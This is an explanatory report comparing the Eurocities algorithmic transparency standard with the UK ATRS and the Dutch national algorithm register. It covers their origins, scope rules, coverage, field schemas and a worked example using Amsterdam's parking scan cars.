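# The Eurocities algorithmic transparency standard compared with the UK and Dutch national algorithm registers

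## What the three instruments are and where they came from

An algorithm register is a public list describing the algorithms that one or more public bodies use. On its register's website, the Dutch government describes an algorithm as a set of rules that a computer follows automatically to solve a problem or answer a question. That covers both simple decision trees and trained AI models. Governments publish registers so that residents, journalists and oversight bodies can see where software affects public decisions and question its use.

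Three European instruments set out how to describe an algorithm in a public register. The UK government published the first version of its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021. The Dutch government opened a national register, the Algoritmeregister (the Dutch register), in December 2022, and its records follow the Publicatiestandaard (the Publication Standard). Eurocities, a network of more than 200 larger European cities, released its Algorithmic Transparency Standard (the Eurocities standard) in January 2023. All three cover roughly the same information: what a tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and how people oversee it. However, they are different kinds of instrument, and an official disclosing an algorithm has different work to do under each.

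### Schema, template and register

A record is one entry in a register and describes one algorithm or tool. A schema lists the fields in a record, the type of each field, and whether an official must fill it in. Three days after publishing their first schema, UK officials changed the type of two fields, "website" and "source data url", from plain text to web address, according to the update notes to GOV.UK's archive of the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2021). A person reading a record would not notice the change, but a program that checks records against the schema could now reject text such as "see our homepage" in either field.

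A template is a form with a list of fields for an official to complete. A register holds the completed records. A public body can have a schema without a register, as some of the cities that helped write the Eurocities standard did when it came out. In *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms* (Wray, 2023), Tanguy De Lestre of the Brussels region's IT agency said that the next step in Brussels "might be an algorithm register, it might be something else".

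Eurocities provides the schema, but each city has to find or build somewhere to publish its register. *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023), a set of workshop slides, links to the schema as a CSV template, an Excel template and a JSON schema (a format that lets software check a record automatically), along with a seven-step guide to starting a register. Wray adds that any municipality, or even a private company, could use the schema.

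For the UK instrument, the ATRS, officials fill in a template and publish the completed record on GOV.UK, the government's website. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), then the part of the Cabinet Office in charge of the work, wrote an underlying schema to keep the records consistent. Because the records are in one place, the UK has something close to a register. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024) includes the ATRS in its case studies of repositories of public algorithms.

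The Netherlands has both a schema and a register. The Publication Standard defines the fields, and algoritmes.overheid.nl shows the records of ministries, agencies, provinces and municipalities in one place. Organisations may also keep their own registers.

### The order of events

The first registers were those of Amsterdam and Helsinki, which Wray says both launched in September 2020. Helsinki created its register partly to keep the public's trust. In Eurocities' *How does your city use and manage your digital data?* (2023), Pasi Rautio, a service manager in the city's strategy department, explained that Finns trust the public sector a great deal and that the city could lose that trust if it used technologies some people fear without being open about them. Rautio did not know whether the city, which has almost 40,000 employees, had registered every algorithm.

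In the same month, the UK government committed to exploring transparency mechanisms in its National Data Strategy, and a year later it promised a standard in its National AI Strategy. The first version appeared on 29 November 2021. *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021), the blog post that announced it, describes how CDDO chose the contents. Workshops with officials and outside experts produced a list of the information people wanted. CDDO then checked which of it the public sector already collected. Finally, it ran a three-week deliberative study with the research firm BritainThinks and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, in which members of the public designed transparency measures.

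The two tiers came from that study. Tier 1 briefly explains to general readers how and why a body uses the tool. Tier 2 is for journalists, academics and campaigners. In the first version, it had five parts: ownership and responsibility, the tool itself, the decision and its human oversight, the data, and the risks with their mitigations and impact assessments (structured reviews of a system's likely effects).

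CDDO named Amsterdam and Helsinki as pioneers, alongside New York City and the governments of France and the Netherlands. It did not say that it had taken any field or any part of the structure from either city. Its designers clearly knew of the two cities' registers and may have studied them closely, but CDDO attributes the standard's contents to the British workshops and the public study.

Pilots followed, with participants including Bristol City Council, several police forces and the Food Standards Agency. The first completed records appeared in June 2022. That October, CDDO and CDEI put a revised version on GitHub. According to CDEI's *Developing the Algorithmic Transparency Standard in the open* (2022), they had added metadata fields such as the date of publication, merged the technical specification with the section on data, and introduced fields on model performance and data quality.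 They also added an optional field for a longer description, because pilot teams wanted to describe a tool fully in one place. GOV.UK's archive now holds versions 1.1 and 2.1, with a log of the changes between them. The word "Recording" was added to the title during the standard's development.

Dutch work on a shared schema began before the first UK release. The four largest cities, the provinces, the police and Rijkswaterstaat (the national agency for roads and waterways) were already working together on algorithms when Loonen (2021) drew up an inventory for the province of Noord-Brabant's register. Nouws (2022) reported in *Toekomstverkenning consortium publieke controle op algoritmes* that their consortium, Publieke controle op algoritmes ("public control of algorithms"), finished its assignment after a year with four instruments. The consortium also developed a metadata standard, in effect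 a schema, in public. The earliest entries still visible in Algoritmeregister's *Issues*, the public list of questions about that standard on GitHub, date from July 2021.

The Dutch national register opened on 21 December 2022, after parliament passed one motion asking for a register and another asking for a duty to use it. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a user study by a foundation that runs digital projects for the government, reports that the register launched with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations. Staff had entered the records by hand. Several draft versions of the schema were in use at once during the first year. The Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024) date the final version 1.0 to December 2023. Editors have had to use it for every new description since February 2024, but they may still edit existing records in the older versions.

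The Eurocities release came four weeks after the Dutch launch, on 19 January 2023.

### How nine cities agreed on one schema

Eurocities' press release *Nine cities set standards for the transparent use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) credits seven cities with developing the schema: Barcelona, Bologna, the Brussels Capital Region, Eindhoven, Mannheim, Rotterdam and Sofia. The nine cities in the title also include Amsterdam and Helsinki, because the seven worked from their example. The group met through Eurocities' Digital Forum Lab, which turns one city's good practice into something other cities can copy.

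According to the slides from March 2023, the cities first decided what a register was for. Next, they identified the functions a register needs to serve those goals, and then the information those functions depend on, ranking both by priority. They wrote this information down as fields in a common baseline schema, which they then validated. For instance, if a city wants residents to be able to contest a decision, the register has to include instructions for doing so, and the schema therefore needs a field for the objection procedure, which the Eurocities standard has. Finally, the cities met regularly to discuss how each was getting on with its own register.

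The work took about half a year. An outside data expert tested the schema with specialists from the cities. The autumn timetable also included a session on working with registers that drew on Amsterdam's experience, a session from Rotterdam on preventing bias in AI, and drop-in meetings every two weeks. Some participants cared most about data transparency and others about citizens' participation, while officials in Brussels worried about giving people more information than they could use. Agreeing on a minimum set of fields was a sensible way to accommodate these differences, since each city remains free to add its own.

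### The common ancestor of the Eurocities and Dutch schemas

Both publishers acknowledge that their schemas draw on Amsterdam's register, though for the Dutch one it was one source among many. Eurocities does so in its press release. The Dutch acknowledgement is in *Stand van zaken Algoritmeregister* (2022), a letter to parliament from Alexandra van Huffelen, then State Secretary at the Interior Ministry (Ministerie van BZK), sent on the day of the register's launch. Van Huffelen explained that the first version of the register used the consortium's metadata standard, which drew on many sources, among them the audit framework of the Netherlands Court of Audit, several methods of impact assessment, and existing registers "including that of the municipality of Amsterdam".

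Technical evidence suggests that the Eurocities project started from the Dutch consortium's work. The code for the Eurocities project website, *algorithmregister.github.io*, is a fork of the Dutch project's website, meaning a GitHub copy that keeps a visible link to its original. This shows that the Eurocities team reused the Dutch site, but not necessarily the Dutch fields. The download links are better evidence that it reused the fields. All three Eurocities files are hosted at standaard.algoritmeregister.org, an address with a Dutch name that matches the consortium's project, and all three carry the version number 0.3.1. Some of the same people were also involved, since Amsterdam and Rotterdam, two of the four largest Dutch cities, belonged to both groups.

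The fields also look related. In Centric's *Inventarisatie algoritmes 2023* (2023), a Dutch software supplier describes its products using version 0.4.0 of the Dutch schema, with headings in Dutch for "methods and models", "human intervention" and "objection procedure". The same three labels appear in the Eurocities slides. Anyone designing a register might choose "human intervention" independently, but "methods and models" is more distinctive. The shared source in Amsterdam, the copied website, the common address and the matching labels make a common origin close to certain.

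The Eurocities schema is numbered 0.3.1, and the Dutch register also recognises a version 0.3.1. The two may well be the same document, but this is unproven. Ministerie van BZK's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024) allows four values for a record's schema version, 0.3.0, 0.3.1, 0.4.0 and 1.0.0, but the ministry does not list the fields that belonged to 0.3.1. Eurocities does not describe its schema as a version of the Dutch one. The Eurocities slides also mention training data, data bias and considered alternatives, none of which has its own heading in Centric's list. However, Centric worked from the later 0.4.0, and the Dutch editors could have dropped those fields in between. Until someone compares the two 0.3.1 files field by field, an official should not assume that a Eurocities record is valid under the Dutch 0.3.1.

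### Who maintains them now

| Instrument | Maintainer | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Eurocities standard | Eurocities | 0.3.1, on offer in March 2023 |
| ATRS | CDDO and CDEI in October 2022; since then probably the Government Digital Service | Later than 2.1 |
| Publication Standard | Dutch Interior Ministry, with the government IT agency Logius as editor | Schema 1.0.0 (December 2023); document 1.0.10 (consultation version, 29 November 2024) |

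The Dutch entry has two numbers because the ministry revises the document more often than the schema. Under the November 2024 text, officials still enter 1.0.0 as the schema version. The register itself is being maintained, and the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 published descriptions on 5 June 2026, more than thirteen times the number at launch. It also showed 513 affiliated organisations, but that figure cannot be compared with the original 14 because many affiliated municipalities have not yet published anything.

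In 2022, CDDO and CDEI promised to review the UK standard every six months. GOV.UK now lists version 2.1 under previous versions and links to a newer one, so revisions continued. In January 2025, the government merged CDDO into the Government Digital Service, which probably maintains the standard now.

Of the three instruments, the Eurocities standard is the least clearly maintained. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard*, a directory entry last modified in July 2026, lists the standard as active with Eurocities as its parent organisation, and the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights gives cities that want to adopt the schema a contact in Barcelona. Neither is evidence that anyone has changed a field in the schema since 2023. A city that adopts the standard should probably plan to maintain its own copy.

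## Deciding whether an algorithm must be registered

Of the three instruments, only the UK's ATRS imposes a binding duty to publish, and only on central government. Dutch public bodies face political pressure to publish because ministers have promised parliament that they will, but no law requires it. A city that adopts the Eurocities standard decides for itself what goes in its register.

### The UK duty on central government

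The UK government made the ATRS mandatory for its departments on 6 February 2024, in its response to a consultation on AI regulation. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy*, published on 17 December 2024, set out the detailed rules. The requirement applies to ministerial and non-ministerial departments, and to arm's-length bodies (executive agencies and similar organisations) that provide public or frontline services or routinely deal with the public. It therefore covers HM Land Registry but probably not the National Infrastructure Commission. It also excludes bodies that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover. The first phase covered sixteen ministries and the tax authority, and the second covers all other bodies in scope.

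Councils and police forces are not central government under this definition, and the policy mentions neither. The ATRS is only "recommended" to them. The government has said it intends to extend the duty to the wider public sector over time, but the policy gives no date. Councils can still choose to publish on GOV.UK, as Camden Council in London has done for RentSense, a tool that identifies tenants falling behind on their rent.

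A tool used by a covered body needs a record if it has a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect, or if it interacts directly with the public. A tool can have "significant influence" even if it only assists a decision, for example by scoring cases before a person looks at them. A process has "public effect" if, for example, it affects people's rights or their eligibility for a programme. Models that support general policy, such as a forecast of demand for a public service, usually don't need a record because they don't influence decisions about particular people.

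Whether software must be registered depends more on where a public body uses it than on what it does. A department that digitises an archive with text-recognition software does not need a record for it, but one that uses the same software to read application forms does, because the software might misread some people's handwriting and so affect their chances. A language model that summarises consultation responses is in scope, but a civil servant's use of Microsoft Copilot to write up meetings is not.

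Some of the policy's examples are harder to defend. For example, it excludes an algorithm that decides whether two database records belong to the same person, but a wrong match could affect a later decision about that person's benefit or visa. An official with a tool like this should probably check how the matched data is used before ruling the tool out of scope.

The duty rests on government policy rather than an Act of Parliament, and it is mildly enforced. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) links the duty to the approval of digital spending. A department whose spending request has a high enough risk or assurance rating must explain how it is meeting the commitment, by publishing a record or showing how it plans to. If it answers "no", it must say why, but it does not automatically lose the money.

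### The Dutch categories

The Dutch guideline for publication sorts algorithms into categories A to D, which the health ministry used and listed in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van VWS, 2024). Category A covers high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, B covers algorithms with an impact on the people concerned, C covers algorithms worth publishing for other reasons, such as demystification or public debate, and D covers grounds for exception. The first three correspond to the register's current publication categories. The Algorithm Register's dashboard shows how many records each held on 5 June 2026.

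| Publication category | Guideline letter | Records |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI system | A | 41 |
| Impactful algorithm | B | 653 |
| Other algorithm | C | 757 |

The term "high-risk" can mislead because the health ministry's promise to register its "high-risk algorithms" covered categories A and B, whereas the register's label "high-risk AI system" covers only category A.

Choosing between B and C requires judgement. The health ministry put a selection model for the re-registration of healthcare professionals in B, and a model that rates the relevance of documents for freedom of information requests in C. Both choices look reasonable, but the ministry also put the health inspectorate's risk model for nursing and care in C. If inspectors use that model to decide which providers to visit, it resembles a British tool that rates vehicle-testing garages by risk so that inspectors can prioritise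 their visits. The British tool has an ATRS record and seems to meet the UK test for mandatory publication.

Six bodies under the ministry concluded that they used no algorithms in scope. One was the CAK, which bills patients for their share of the cost of long-term care, so an outsider might have expected it to use at least one.

### The Dutch law that has not arrived

In 2022 the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it would legally require at least high-risk algorithms to be registered. The house later backed a motion by the MP Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz. Computable reported that the motion called on the government to register every new high-risk algorithm in central government and subject it to a human rights assessment. Motions put political pressure on ministers but are not legally binding.

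The Interior Ministry then moved away from legislation. After exploring the options, its officials concluded in Ministerie van BZK's *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (2025) that a legal duty would slow registration, take a lot of time and money, and require a costly system of supervision. The title of one document attached to that note translates as "decision on compulsory self-regulation", which is a fair description of the policy that followed. On 9 September 2025 the State Secretary, E. van Marum, told parliament in a letter from Ministerie van BZK (2025) that a legal duty was not opportune for now.

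No statutory duty seems to have followed by the end of 2026. The statement "That obligation is coming" on the Algorithm Register's page about itself relies on an announcement from December 2022, so the 2025 letter is a better guide for officials. A members' bill, which Six Dijkstra and Kathmann explain in *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, would subject the government's risk-profiling algorithms to qualitative and quantitative tests to prevent discrimination, but its stated object is testing rather than registration.

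The Dutch ministries promised to register the high-risk AI systems they use by the end of 2025. Their deadlines for impactful algorithms vary. Ministerie van EZ, the economic affairs ministry, aimed for March 2026, and another ministry told the Tweede Kamer (2025) that it planned to finish by the end of 2026. Municipalities have made no such collective promise to parliament.

The AI Act will add duties for category A that do not depend on the Dutch register. From December 2027, certain organisations will have to carry out a test before they use a high-risk system (Monterie, *AP waarschuwt*, 2026). The Act also sets up an EU database of high-risk systems.

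### Cities that use the Eurocities standard

Eurocities has no policy on which algorithms a city should register. Adopting its standard is voluntary, and the standard covers how to describe an algorithm that a city has already chosen to register. Each city must therefore decide whether to include simple decision rules or only AI, whether to include software from suppliers, and whether its departments must register their algorithms.

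A city should write down its rule for deciding which algorithms to register. Without a written rule, people outside the city government can't tell whether an algorithm is missing because it was out of scope or because a department forgot about it. A city that has no rule yet could reasonably copy the UK test, which is short and comes with a page of examples. Dutch cities have good reason to use the national categories, since they need them for the national register anyway.

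### When a record is due

In the UK, the duty to register a tool starts at its beta or pilot phase and continues while the tool is in production. Teams may submit records earlier. When a team retires a registered tool, it changes the phase field to "Retired" and GOV.UK updates the entry. The guidance to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* is inconsistent about pilots, first calling for publication when a tool is piloted or deployed, then limiting it to tools in production. Pilots need a record because the scope policy is more recent than that text.

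The Dutch schema has three statuses: in development, in use and out of use. The Eurocities standard has seven, so a city can show more precisely how far a project has got. Neither schema requires anyone to publish at a particular stage. A resident who reads about a system while the city is still designing it can object before the city has paid for it, but all three instruments leave the decision to publish that early to the body concerned. The UK guidance does recommend that teams start filling in the template during design, partly because the information is easier to collect then.

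### What a body may withhold

The UK policy bases its exemptions on freedom of information law. Officials consider how their team would respond if it had written a full internal record of the tool and someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. If the team would release the whole record, it should publish everything in it. If it would black out parts, it should remove those parts or describe them more vaguely. If it could not even confirm that the tool exists, it should publish nothing. According to the policy, this last case should be rare.

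Teams can usually protect sensitive information by using vaguer wording. For example, a team worried about fraudsters gaming its model can name the broad type of data instead of each source. If a team must withhold a whole field, the policy recommends writing "EXEMPT" there with a general reason, such as national security. The guidance also advises teams that can publish nothing to complete the record and keep it internally, because the work makes them think through risks and accountability.

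Commercial confidentiality needs the most care, since so many tools come from suppliers. The policy warns that a broad reading of this exemption would defeat its purpose, and tells public bodies to make their expectations clear when they invite tenders. (Officials who want to cite the exemption need section 43 of the Act. The policy gives it as section 23 in one place, which is a slip.)

The Dutch guideline handles exceptions through category D. The Eurocities standard leaves them to each city, which will presumably rely on its national law on access to information.

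### How much the registers cover

The UK repository held 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the preceding twelve months, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The most recent batches included 26 records from central government and 10 from devolved administrations and local government.

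The Dutch register is far larger than the UK's. It grew from 675 records at the start of 2025 to 1,034 that July and 1,450 in June 2026. It is larger partly because its scope is wider. It includes records from municipalities and provinces, and about half of its records are for "other algorithms", many of which would not need a record under the UK policy.

Dutch coverage is also uneven. Amsterdam had 69 records, Utrecht 45, The Hague 43 and Rotterdam 28, so the four largest cities accounted for about an eighth of the register. Maastricht and Zwolle had joined the register but published nothing. Eleven of the twelve provinces had published records, but only six of the 25 safety regions, which coordinate emergency services, and two of the 25 regional public health services had done so.

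There seems to be no public count for the Eurocities standard. Three of the nine cities behind it, Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Eindhoven, publish in the Dutch national register, where records follow the Publication Standard. The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers predate the Eurocities standard. None of this shows that any of the nine cities runs a register that uses the Eurocities schema.

### What the registers leave out

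A count of records means little without an estimate of how many there should be. The Open State Foundation (2024), a Dutch open-government campaign group, calculated with its partners that after two years the Dutch register held only 2% of the government's impactful algorithms. The register had 675 records a few weeks later, which implies a total of up to about 34,000. If the estimate is right, even the 1,450 records of June 2026 would cover 4% at most. The estimate could be badly wrong, but the government was poorly placed to correct it, having told the Tweede Kamer during the 2022–2023 session that it did not know how many high-risk algorithms central government used.

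Which algorithms a register omits matters more than how many. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen made this point in *Dutch Comfort* (2021), a reply to an editorial praising the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers. They observed that the two cities had listed a few largely uncontentious systems, while the harm from government algorithms had come from elsewhere, above all from welfare. They called the result "ethics theater". Their criticism fits today's Dutch register less well, since it has 653 records for algorithms that officials themselves classed as impactful. But each public body still chooses what to enter and still has an incentive to begin with the harmless cases.

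Algorithms also go unregistered because some public bodies have no process for registering those they buy. The Dutch central government's audit service examined 37 records from ten national bodies, and Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that five of the ten had no such process. Two called this a blind spot. It was also not always clear whether the developer or the user of an algorithm should register it. The problem is probably worse in municipalities, which rely heavily on suppliers.

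The UK policy requires bodies to publish records for the tools they use, whoever built them. Each department also has a named contact who must map its tools, though the mapping may not be complete. When the government published a new batch of records alongside the scope policy, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research body, welcomed them but told UKAuthority that there was "still a long way to go to improve public trust" and that it was too early to judge the mandate.

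### The case for starting with voluntary publication

A voluntary register lets officials learn how to describe an algorithm before anyone can penalise them for doing it badly. Nieuwenhuizen (2024), who studied Dutch municipalities, found that registration also makes officials reflect on the algorithms they use. This benefit is possible even if no resident reads the record, but officials have to take the exercise seriously, and a legal duty might encourage some of them to fill in the fields as fast as possible.

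The Dutch ministry argues, more practically, that writing a law and setting up a supervisor would take effort that could go into registering algorithms. According to UK guidance, writing a record takes only three to five hours once a team has the information. Most of the effort presumably goes into finding the algorithms and checking that none is missing, and a useful voluntary register also requires finding them.

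The UK's experience suggests that a legal or policy duty speeds up registration. The repository had about six records after more than two years of voluntary publication, and it gained 53 more in roughly the first year after publication became mandatory. The Dutch register reached 1,450 records without a law, but public bodies were under pressure to register. Parliament passed motions, ministries set deadlines, the government began to report progress in its annual report on operations, and the dashboard names the municipalities that have published nothing.

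This kind of pressure seems to get many algorithms registered, but it works less well on an agency with a reason to stay quiet. On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) relayed a report in de Volkskrant that the Dutch benefits agency had still not registered an algorithm it had used since 2022. The algorithm looks for parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that the agency can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024, most of whom the agency had found through the algorithm. In May 2025 the Court of Audit found serious flaws and worried that the agency could investigate fraud using what parents told their advisers, whose notes were open to colleagues who look for abuse. Under the UK test, this tool would almost certainly need a record. In the Netherlands, critics can complain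 that it has none, but they can't point to a law that the agency has broken by not registering it.

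## Filling in the record: shared and differing fields

An official can publish an algorithm in the Dutch register after filling in eight fields. The UK guidance lists fifty fields, and officials have to fill in twenty of them again for each additional model in the tool. Like the Dutch register, the Eurocities standard relies on free text, but it has separate fields for several subjects that Dutch officials have to fit under broader headings.

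### How each schema is laid out

Eurocities sorts its fields into six groups, and its workshop slides give examples from five of them. Basic information covers the name, a short description, the responsible organisation, the department and a contact email. The use case group covers the decision-making process, goals, impact, risks and risk category. The data group covers source data, training data, data bias and the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which reviews the risks to people's privacy. The algorithm group covers the type of algorithm, its methods and models, and the alternatives the city considered. Oversight covers performance monitoring, human intervention and the objection procedure. The last group, metadata, describes the record itself.

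The Dutch Publication Standard has 32 fields in four groups.

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| General information | Name, short description, organisation, theme, status, start date, end date, contact details, link to public page, publication category, link to source record |
| Responsible use | Purpose and impact, considerations, human intervention, risk management, legal basis, link to legal basis, title of legal basis, link to processing register, impact assessments, link to impact assessment, explanation of impact assessments |
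| Operation | Data, link to data source, title of data source, technical operation, supplier, link to source code |
| Metadata | Language, schema version, source ID, search terms |

An official must fill in eight fields: name, short description, organisation, status, contact details, publication category, language and schema version. Ministerie van BZK states in its introduction that no field is legally mandatory yet, but that the register will not publish a record if any of these eight is empty. None of them covers data, risks or human oversight, so a body could publish a valid record containing little more than a 350-character description. For some of the other fields, such as considerations and risk management, the website should at least display "Field not filled in" when they are empty.

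The UK guidance divides its fifty fields as follows.

| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Name, description, website, contact email |
| Tier 2: owner and responsibility | Organisation, team, senior responsible owner, external supplier involvement, supplier name, supplier identifier, supplier role, procurement procedure, supplier's terms of access to data |
| Tier 2: description and rationale | Detailed description, scope, benefit, previous process, alternatives considered |
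| Tier 2: decision-making process | Process integration, information provided, human decisions and review, frequency and scale of use, required training, appeals and review |
| Tier 2: tool | System architecture, phase, maintenance, models |
| Tier 2: model | Name, version, task, input, output, architecture, performance, datasets, purposes of datasets |
| Tier 2: data | Name, modality (such as tables or images), description, quantities, sensitive attributes, completeness and representativeness, web address, collection, cleaning, sharing agreements, access and storage |
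| Tier 2: risks and impact assessments | Impact assessments, risks with mitigations |

The form is a spreadsheet with one sheet for Tier 1 and eight for Tier 2, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), a page last updated in May 2025. The guidance text dates from 2024, so the current sheets may differ from this list in places. Teams should complete every section, although the guidance makes the detailed description optional. An earlier field table, OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard in a standard format iteration 2* (2022), also marked the supplier's terms of access to data as optional.

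### Which fields correspond

The table below compares Eurocities 0.3.1, the fields in the UK guidance and version 1.0 of the Dutch schema. "Required" means something different in each column. The Dutch register will not publish a record without its required fields. In the UK, the ATRS team checks before publication that a body has completed every field that applies to its tool. The Eurocities schema marks some fields as required, but nobody enforces the requirement.

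The Eurocities column draws on the slides and on *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026), which compares the Eurocities and Dutch schemas. Where neither source shows whether a Eurocities field is required, the table gives only the field's form. "Not listed" means that the field appears in neither source, though the schema may still include it.

| Information | Eurocities standard | ATRS | Dutch register |
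|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Separate | Separate, required | Separate, required |
| Description | Separate | Separate, required | Separate, required |
| Owner | Separate | Separate, required | Separate, required |
| Contact | Separate | Separate, required | Separate, required |
| Status | Separate | Separate, required | Separate, required |
| Purpose | Separate | Part of scope, required | Separate, optional |
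| Alternatives considered | Separate | Separate, required | Part of considerations, optional |
| Legal basis | Included, form unclear | Absent | Separate, optional |
| Supplier | Not listed | Separate, required | Separate, optional |
| Input data | Separate, required | Separate, required | Part of data, optional |
| Training data | Separate, required | Separate, required | Part of data, optional |
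| Bias | Separate, optional | Part of model performance, required | Part of risk management, optional |
| Human involvement | Separate, required | Separate, required | Separate, optional |
| Performance | Separate, required | Separate, required | Absent |
| Objection or appeal | Separate, required | Separate, required | Absent |
| Risks | Separate | Separate, required | Separate, optional |
| Impact assessments | Separate | Separate, required | Separate, optional |
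| Source code | Not listed | Absent | Separate, optional |

The Eurocities entry for legal basis relies on Ajuntament de Barcelona's *A transparent and ethical municipal register for algorithms to improve public services* (2023), which lists the legal framework among the things people will be able to consult.

All three schemas have fields for the tool's name, what it does, who runs it and whom to contact. They differ most in the evidence they cover for judging whether the tool works well and treats people fairly.

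### Training data and bias

Training data is what a developer builds a model from, and input data is what the model processes in use. A model can handle today's applications badly because its developer trained it on data from a different period or population, and a reader can suspect this only if the record describes both kinds of data. The Eurocities standard has a required field for each, plus an optional field where a city states whether the data contains biases and how it compensates for them.

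Dutch officials describe both kinds of data in one field. The ministry's instructions invite them to cover data used "in the beginning" to make the algorithm as well as data it uses now. But Peljto and colleagues point out that the field does not separate the two and has no structure for recording where the data came from, when it was collected or whether anyone checked it for bias. The ministry comes closest to addressing bias in its instructions on risk management, where it gives discrimination as an example of a risk.

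Peljto and colleagues describe the Dutch and Eurocities schemas as the two most developed in Europe. The UK template is more developed than either on data, with eleven fields for the data behind each model, including how the team collected and cleaned it, which sensitive attributes it contains, and how well it represents the people affected.

### Models and performance

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance illustrates the model fields with a fictional council that uses software to allocate secondary school places. A neural network estimates each child's travel time to school, and a second model applies the admissions rules, using those estimates as one input. The council fills in the model and data parts once for each model, which brings its record to about seventy entries. In a Dutch record, the council would describe both models in a single field for technical operation,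 limited to 5,000 characters.

That separation is useful because the travel estimates could be inaccurate even if the admissions rules work perfectly. For the admissions model, the council reports a test of demographic parity, which measures how far a child's chance of getting a preferred school is independent of attributes such as sex and religion. If the score for either falls below 0.85, the council reconfigures the model. The council also counts how often staff override the tool and how many appeals succeed. The Dutch schema has no field for results like these.

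When it finalised version 1.0, the Dutch ministry also removed the field for whether an algorithm is self-learning. Officials must now state this in their description of the algorithm's technical operation. A researcher looking for every self-learning system in the register would therefore have to search the text of more than a thousand descriptions instead of sorting by one field.

### Objections, law and suppliers

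The UK and Eurocities schemas both have a field for how someone can challenge an outcome. British teams without an appeals process must write a sentence explaining why. The Dutch register has no such field. Its contact details must lead to somewhere people can ask about an algorithm's consequences, but a resident cannot learn from a contact address how to object or how long they have.

The Dutch schema has three fields for the legal basis, while the UK guidance has none. The Dutch ministry also encourages officials to explain the law's purpose in words a non-lawyer can follow. Another field in the Dutch schema lets officials explain why they did not carry out a particular impact assessment, so readers can tell a deliberate decision from an oversight.

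Dutch officials use one field to name the supplier or state that they developed the algorithm internally. British teams can fill in up to six fields about the supplier, including its role, the procurement procedure and its access to government data. If there is a chain of suppliers, they should explain which company is responsible for which part. The British approach takes more work, but it could reduce the confusion Dutch auditors found over who should register purchased algorithms.

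### One record in three schemas: parking control in Amsterdam

Amsterdam uses cars with cameras to check more than 190,000 parking spaces. Its record in the Algorithm Register, titled *Tax enforcement* in machine-translated English, was current as of 13 July 2026. The software reads each number plate, and the National Parking Register checks whether the driver has a right to park there. If not, an inspector studies photographs of the scene for an exception, such as a driver unloading. In doubtful cases, an inspector goes to the scene. If there is no exception, the city issues a fine.

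The table shows where the main contents of the record would go in each schema.

| Content | Dutch field | Eurocities field | ATRS field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cars without a right to park | Purpose and impact | Goals, impact and decision-making process | Scope and process integration |
| Inspectors' checks | Human intervention | Human intervention | Human decisions and review |
| Fines caused by misread plates | Risk management | Risks | Risks with mitigations |
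| Written objection within six weeks | Risk management | Objection procedure | Appeals and review |
| Plate scans and parking rights | Data | Source data | Model input |
| Finding and reading plates, blurring bystanders | Technical operation | Methods and models | Model task and architecture |
| DPIA | Impact assessments | DPIA | Impact assessments |
| Reasons for choosing scan cars over other methods | Considerations (empty) | Considered alternatives (missing) | Alternatives considered (missing) |
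| Data used to train the plate reader | Data (missing) | Training data (missing) | Data part (missing) |
| Error rates | No field | Performance monitoring (missing) | Model performance (missing) |

The description of human checks carries over almost unchanged. The description of the purpose needs splitting, because Amsterdam used it to explain the whole decision process as well as the goal. The information on how to object would also have to move out of the description of risks, where the city put it because it had no better place for it.

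A British version would need the most new material. Amsterdam does not state which team runs the system, who the senior responsible owner is, what training inspectors receive or what the city did before it had scan cars. It lists four tasks for its algorithms, but a British team would have to find out how many models perform them and describe each one. The city names P1, the company that enforces parking on its behalf, but not the supplier of the plate-reading software. Purmerend's scan car entry in the Algorithm Register names ARVOO/Sigmax as its external provider, so a municipality can publish its supplier's name.

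Amsterdam's record is also incomplete by Dutch standards. It gives no legal basis, and the technical description does not state whether the software is self-learning, although the ministry's instructions require this. The strangest gap is the empty considerations field, because the instructions for it use a parking scan car as their example. The suggested entry is that scan cars check more cars than people can in the same time, that this justifies a higher chance of a wrong fine, and that drivers can always object. The field was already empty in a September 2025 version of the record, the Algorithm Register's *Fiscal enforcement*.

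The city does have figures on errors. Agora Verkehrswende's *Zuverlässigkeit von Scan-Fahrzeugen in Amsterdam (2025)* (2026), a German transport think tank's chart based on the city's analysis, puts the cars' reliability at 99.9% across about 62 million checks a year. About 1.2% of checks led to a fine. Drivers contested 17.7% of the fines, and the city upheld 63.9% of their objections. In most of those cases, the driver had made a mistake and the city excused it. Scanning or interpretation errors accounted for 8.4% of the successful objections, and errors in the parking rights database or in data transmission for 7.6%.

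These percentages imply roughly 7,000 successful objections a year because of scanning errors and another 6,000 because of database or transmission errors. The number of wrong fines is probably higher, since some drivers will have paid without objecting. Amsterdam's record describes misread plates as the main risk and does not mention faulty parking data, which caused almost as many successful objections. A field for performance would have given the city an obvious place to publish these figures.

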